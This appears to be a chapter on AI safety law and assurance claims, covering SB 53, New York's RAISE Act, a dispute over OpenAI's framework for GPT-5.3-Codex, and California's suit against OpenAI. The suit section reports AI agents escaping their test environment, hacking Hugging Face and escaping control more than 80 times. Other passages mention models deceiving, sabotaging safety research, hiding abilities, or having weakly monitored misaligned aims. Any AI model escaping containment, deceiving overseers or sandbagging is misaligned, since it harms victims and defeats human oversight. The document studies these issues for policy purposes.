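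The law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A false claim that a model treats job applicants fairly would instead fall under general deception law.

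During the bill's passage, the legislature added an exception for developers' statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that it tested all its models for dangerous biological knowledge, but it missed one. If the spokesperson relied on a test log that was normally accurate, the exception probably applies. If nobody consulted the log, the spokesperson may have been sincere, but the statement was hardly reasonable.

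The exception covers only statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different subdivision, which has no such exception, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for saying it complied but still be liable for not complying.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual sales. If releasing a model a week early were worth $20 million to a developer, a single fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The threat of a public lawsuit may matter more. After the law passed, the law firm Jenner & Block told clients in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* to expect enforcement from Attorney General Rob Bonta.

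### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

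| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
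| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For readers of assurance claims, the most important difference is New York's specialist office, because it could develop the expertise to question a system card. A developer that advertises compliance with the RAISE Act in December 2026, before the law takes effect, can only be claiming that it is ready to comply.

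### Did OpenAI follow its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex?

The first public dispute about SB 53 began within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and was about how to interpret one requirement.

According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release.

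OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the system card, it said the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, which measure something related.

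If the safeguards were missing, whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on the reading and on the model:

| Reading of the framework | The model has long-range autonomy | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI broke its framework |
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy together trigger them | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI complied |

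The Midas Project is right if OpenAI is wrong on either point. On the second point, the group noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's statement that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy is also weaker than saying the model lacked it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so it had an interest in a strict reading, and OpenAI had an interest in a lenient one. The timing counts against OpenAI, because a company that knew its wording was unclear could have corrected the framework before the release, when the correction would have looked less like an excuse. But safety rules often combine conditions, and a model that can find software flaws but loses track after ten minutes is less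 likely to cause harm on its own than one that can work for days.

Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the dispute:

- The full text of the framework on the release date, including how it words other requirements that combine two conditions.
- Notes and emails from before the release, which would show whether OpenAI's staff already read the requirement as needing both conditions.
- The proxy tests, with their results and the score that OpenAI had decided beforehand would count as long-range autonomy.
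- A record of the safeguards that were running when the model went on sale.

Internal notes would be the strongest evidence of which reading is correct. OpenAI's explanation would be convincing if staff had applied the two-part test to earlier models. If the test first appeared in the week of the release, the system card would look like a change to the framework, and SB 53 requires developers to publish material changes with a justification.

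Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public ruling has decided which reading is right, so a buyer who sees "compliant with SB 53" beside this model is relying on OpenAI's interpretation of its own wording.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a different event. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He calls those statements misleading and says the company broke its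 own internal policies.

In his announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim reported it days later.

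An accident does not prove that an earlier safety promise was false, because a company can describe its precautions accurately and still suffer a failure nobody expected. The most important claims in the complaint are therefore about what OpenAI knew. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs in the weeks before the attack. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the company knew that its assurances had become unreliable. If nobody noticed them, a promise of constant oversight might still have been misleading, but the company could more plausibly say that it believed the promise.

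OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those steps came after July, but the state also has to show that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading, and the company's press statements offer little on that question. No court has ruled on the allegations.

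The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and plaintiffs can use it to enforce other statutes, so a suit may rely on a law that its caption leaves out. The choice of law affects the defence because SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, while under the Unfair Competition Law the state can win by showing that the public was likely to be deceived, even if the company meant no harm.

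It also affects how much OpenAI might have to pay. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, so the state would need more than 400 violations to exceed a single maximum fine under SB 53. Courts have some freedom in counting violations and could count many for a statement that reached many customers. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and, Boone reports, to make the company give up profits from the conduct. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order restricting how it tests models could cost far more than the penalties.

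### Why METR's reason matters

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

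A developer could truthfully advertise that "an independent reviewer agreed that risk was low". The reason behind the agreement tells a reader how long it is likely to last. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model has harmful aims, times the chance that it is capable of causing one, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. In these invented figures, two developers start with the same low risk and then release a more capable model:

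| Reason the risk is low | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak | 10% × 0.1% × 50% = 0.005% | 10% × 5% × 50% = 0.25% |
| The safeguards work | 10% × 50% × 0.1% = 0.005% | 10% × 100% × 0.1% = 0.01% |

The first developer's risk rises fiftyfold, while the second's doubles. The second row is optimistic, because real safeguards may also weaken as models improve. Still, a buyer signing a three-year contract, or a legislator deciding whether a law is urgent, should give much less weight to an assurance based on weak models than to one based on safeguards, because developers are working to make their models stronger.

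METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report alone would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was accurate.

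This counts in favour of outside review, since METR could correct that impression only because Anthropic had shown it the examples. Anthropic also deserves credit for submitting to a review it could not be sure of liking. But METR's conclusion was a best guess about one section of Anthropic's report, and it does not certify the company or its next model.

### Proposals for graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for outside experts to routinely check frontier developers' safety and security claims. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now runs an institute that promotes such audits. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. At the first and lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on one system. At the highest, they check a company continuously, with methods intended to work even if the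 company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The levels would distinguish what the auditor concluded from how thoroughly the auditor investigated, which a phrase such as "independently reviewed" does not do. An opinion that risk is low means less after two weeks with a company's documents than after a year with access to its systems and staff. A published level would let readers see that difference without knowing how audits work.

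Brundage and colleagues also ask for audits by independent experts with deep and secure access to confidential information, and they discuss alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the audited company pays. Paying auditors from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be one way to make leniency less profitable.

The levels would not solve every problem. An audit that only checks whether a developer followed its own framework would give a good result to a company with a weak framework, however deep the audit went. The auditors would have to judge the framework too, and experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Few people outside the developers can assess a frontier model. Companies could also use a level as a badge, advertising a "Level 2 audit" without its findings. Buyers would then know how deep the audit went but not what the auditors found.

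### Whether liability encourages silence

Critics of laws against misleading safety statements expect developers to respond by saying less, because opponents in a lawsuit can quote a developer's frank account of its monitoring. Similarly, the hiring-tool vendor in the earlier example was better off publishing nothing once exposure became likely.

Two lawsuits from November 2026 give this objection some support. Boone reports that Bonta used OpenAI's publications against it, including its October disclosure of weaknesses in its internal monitoring and a research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. In the other, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on company leaders' statements about the dangers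 of AI. The groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms from advanced AI and acknowledge that the companies have been "frank".

In one case, Bonta attacks OpenAI for reassuring the public too much. In the other, the advocacy groups use the companies' warnings as evidence that they knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should neither reassure nor warn.

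Withholding information can also create legal risk. Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, so this became part of the case against the company. The groups' examples include a passage about catastrophic AI incidents from Anthropic's registration statement for selling shares to the public. Securities law can make a company liable for omitting a serious risk from such a document, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to include the warning even though plaintiffs might quote it.

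Neither case shows that developers have become less open. Both suits are only weeks old, and a change would first appear in the system cards and risk reports of 2027. Researchers could count the test results, reported failures and named outside reviewers in each document and compare the counts with those from earlier years. Longer documents with fewer reported failures would support the critics.

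SB 53 deals with part of the problem. A large developer must publish a framework and a report with each model, so it cannot lawfully stay completely silent, though it can be vague. The good-faith exception protects a developer that reports its best understanding and turns out to be wrong. Truthfully admitting a weakness does not violate the ban on misleading statements, but the section does not prevent a plaintiff from quoting the admission in a suit under another law.

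The summaries of internal risk that go to the Office of Emergency Services are more private, since the act exempts them from public records requests. A developer can use them to admit a weakness without giving its opponents something to quote, but its customers will not see the admission either.
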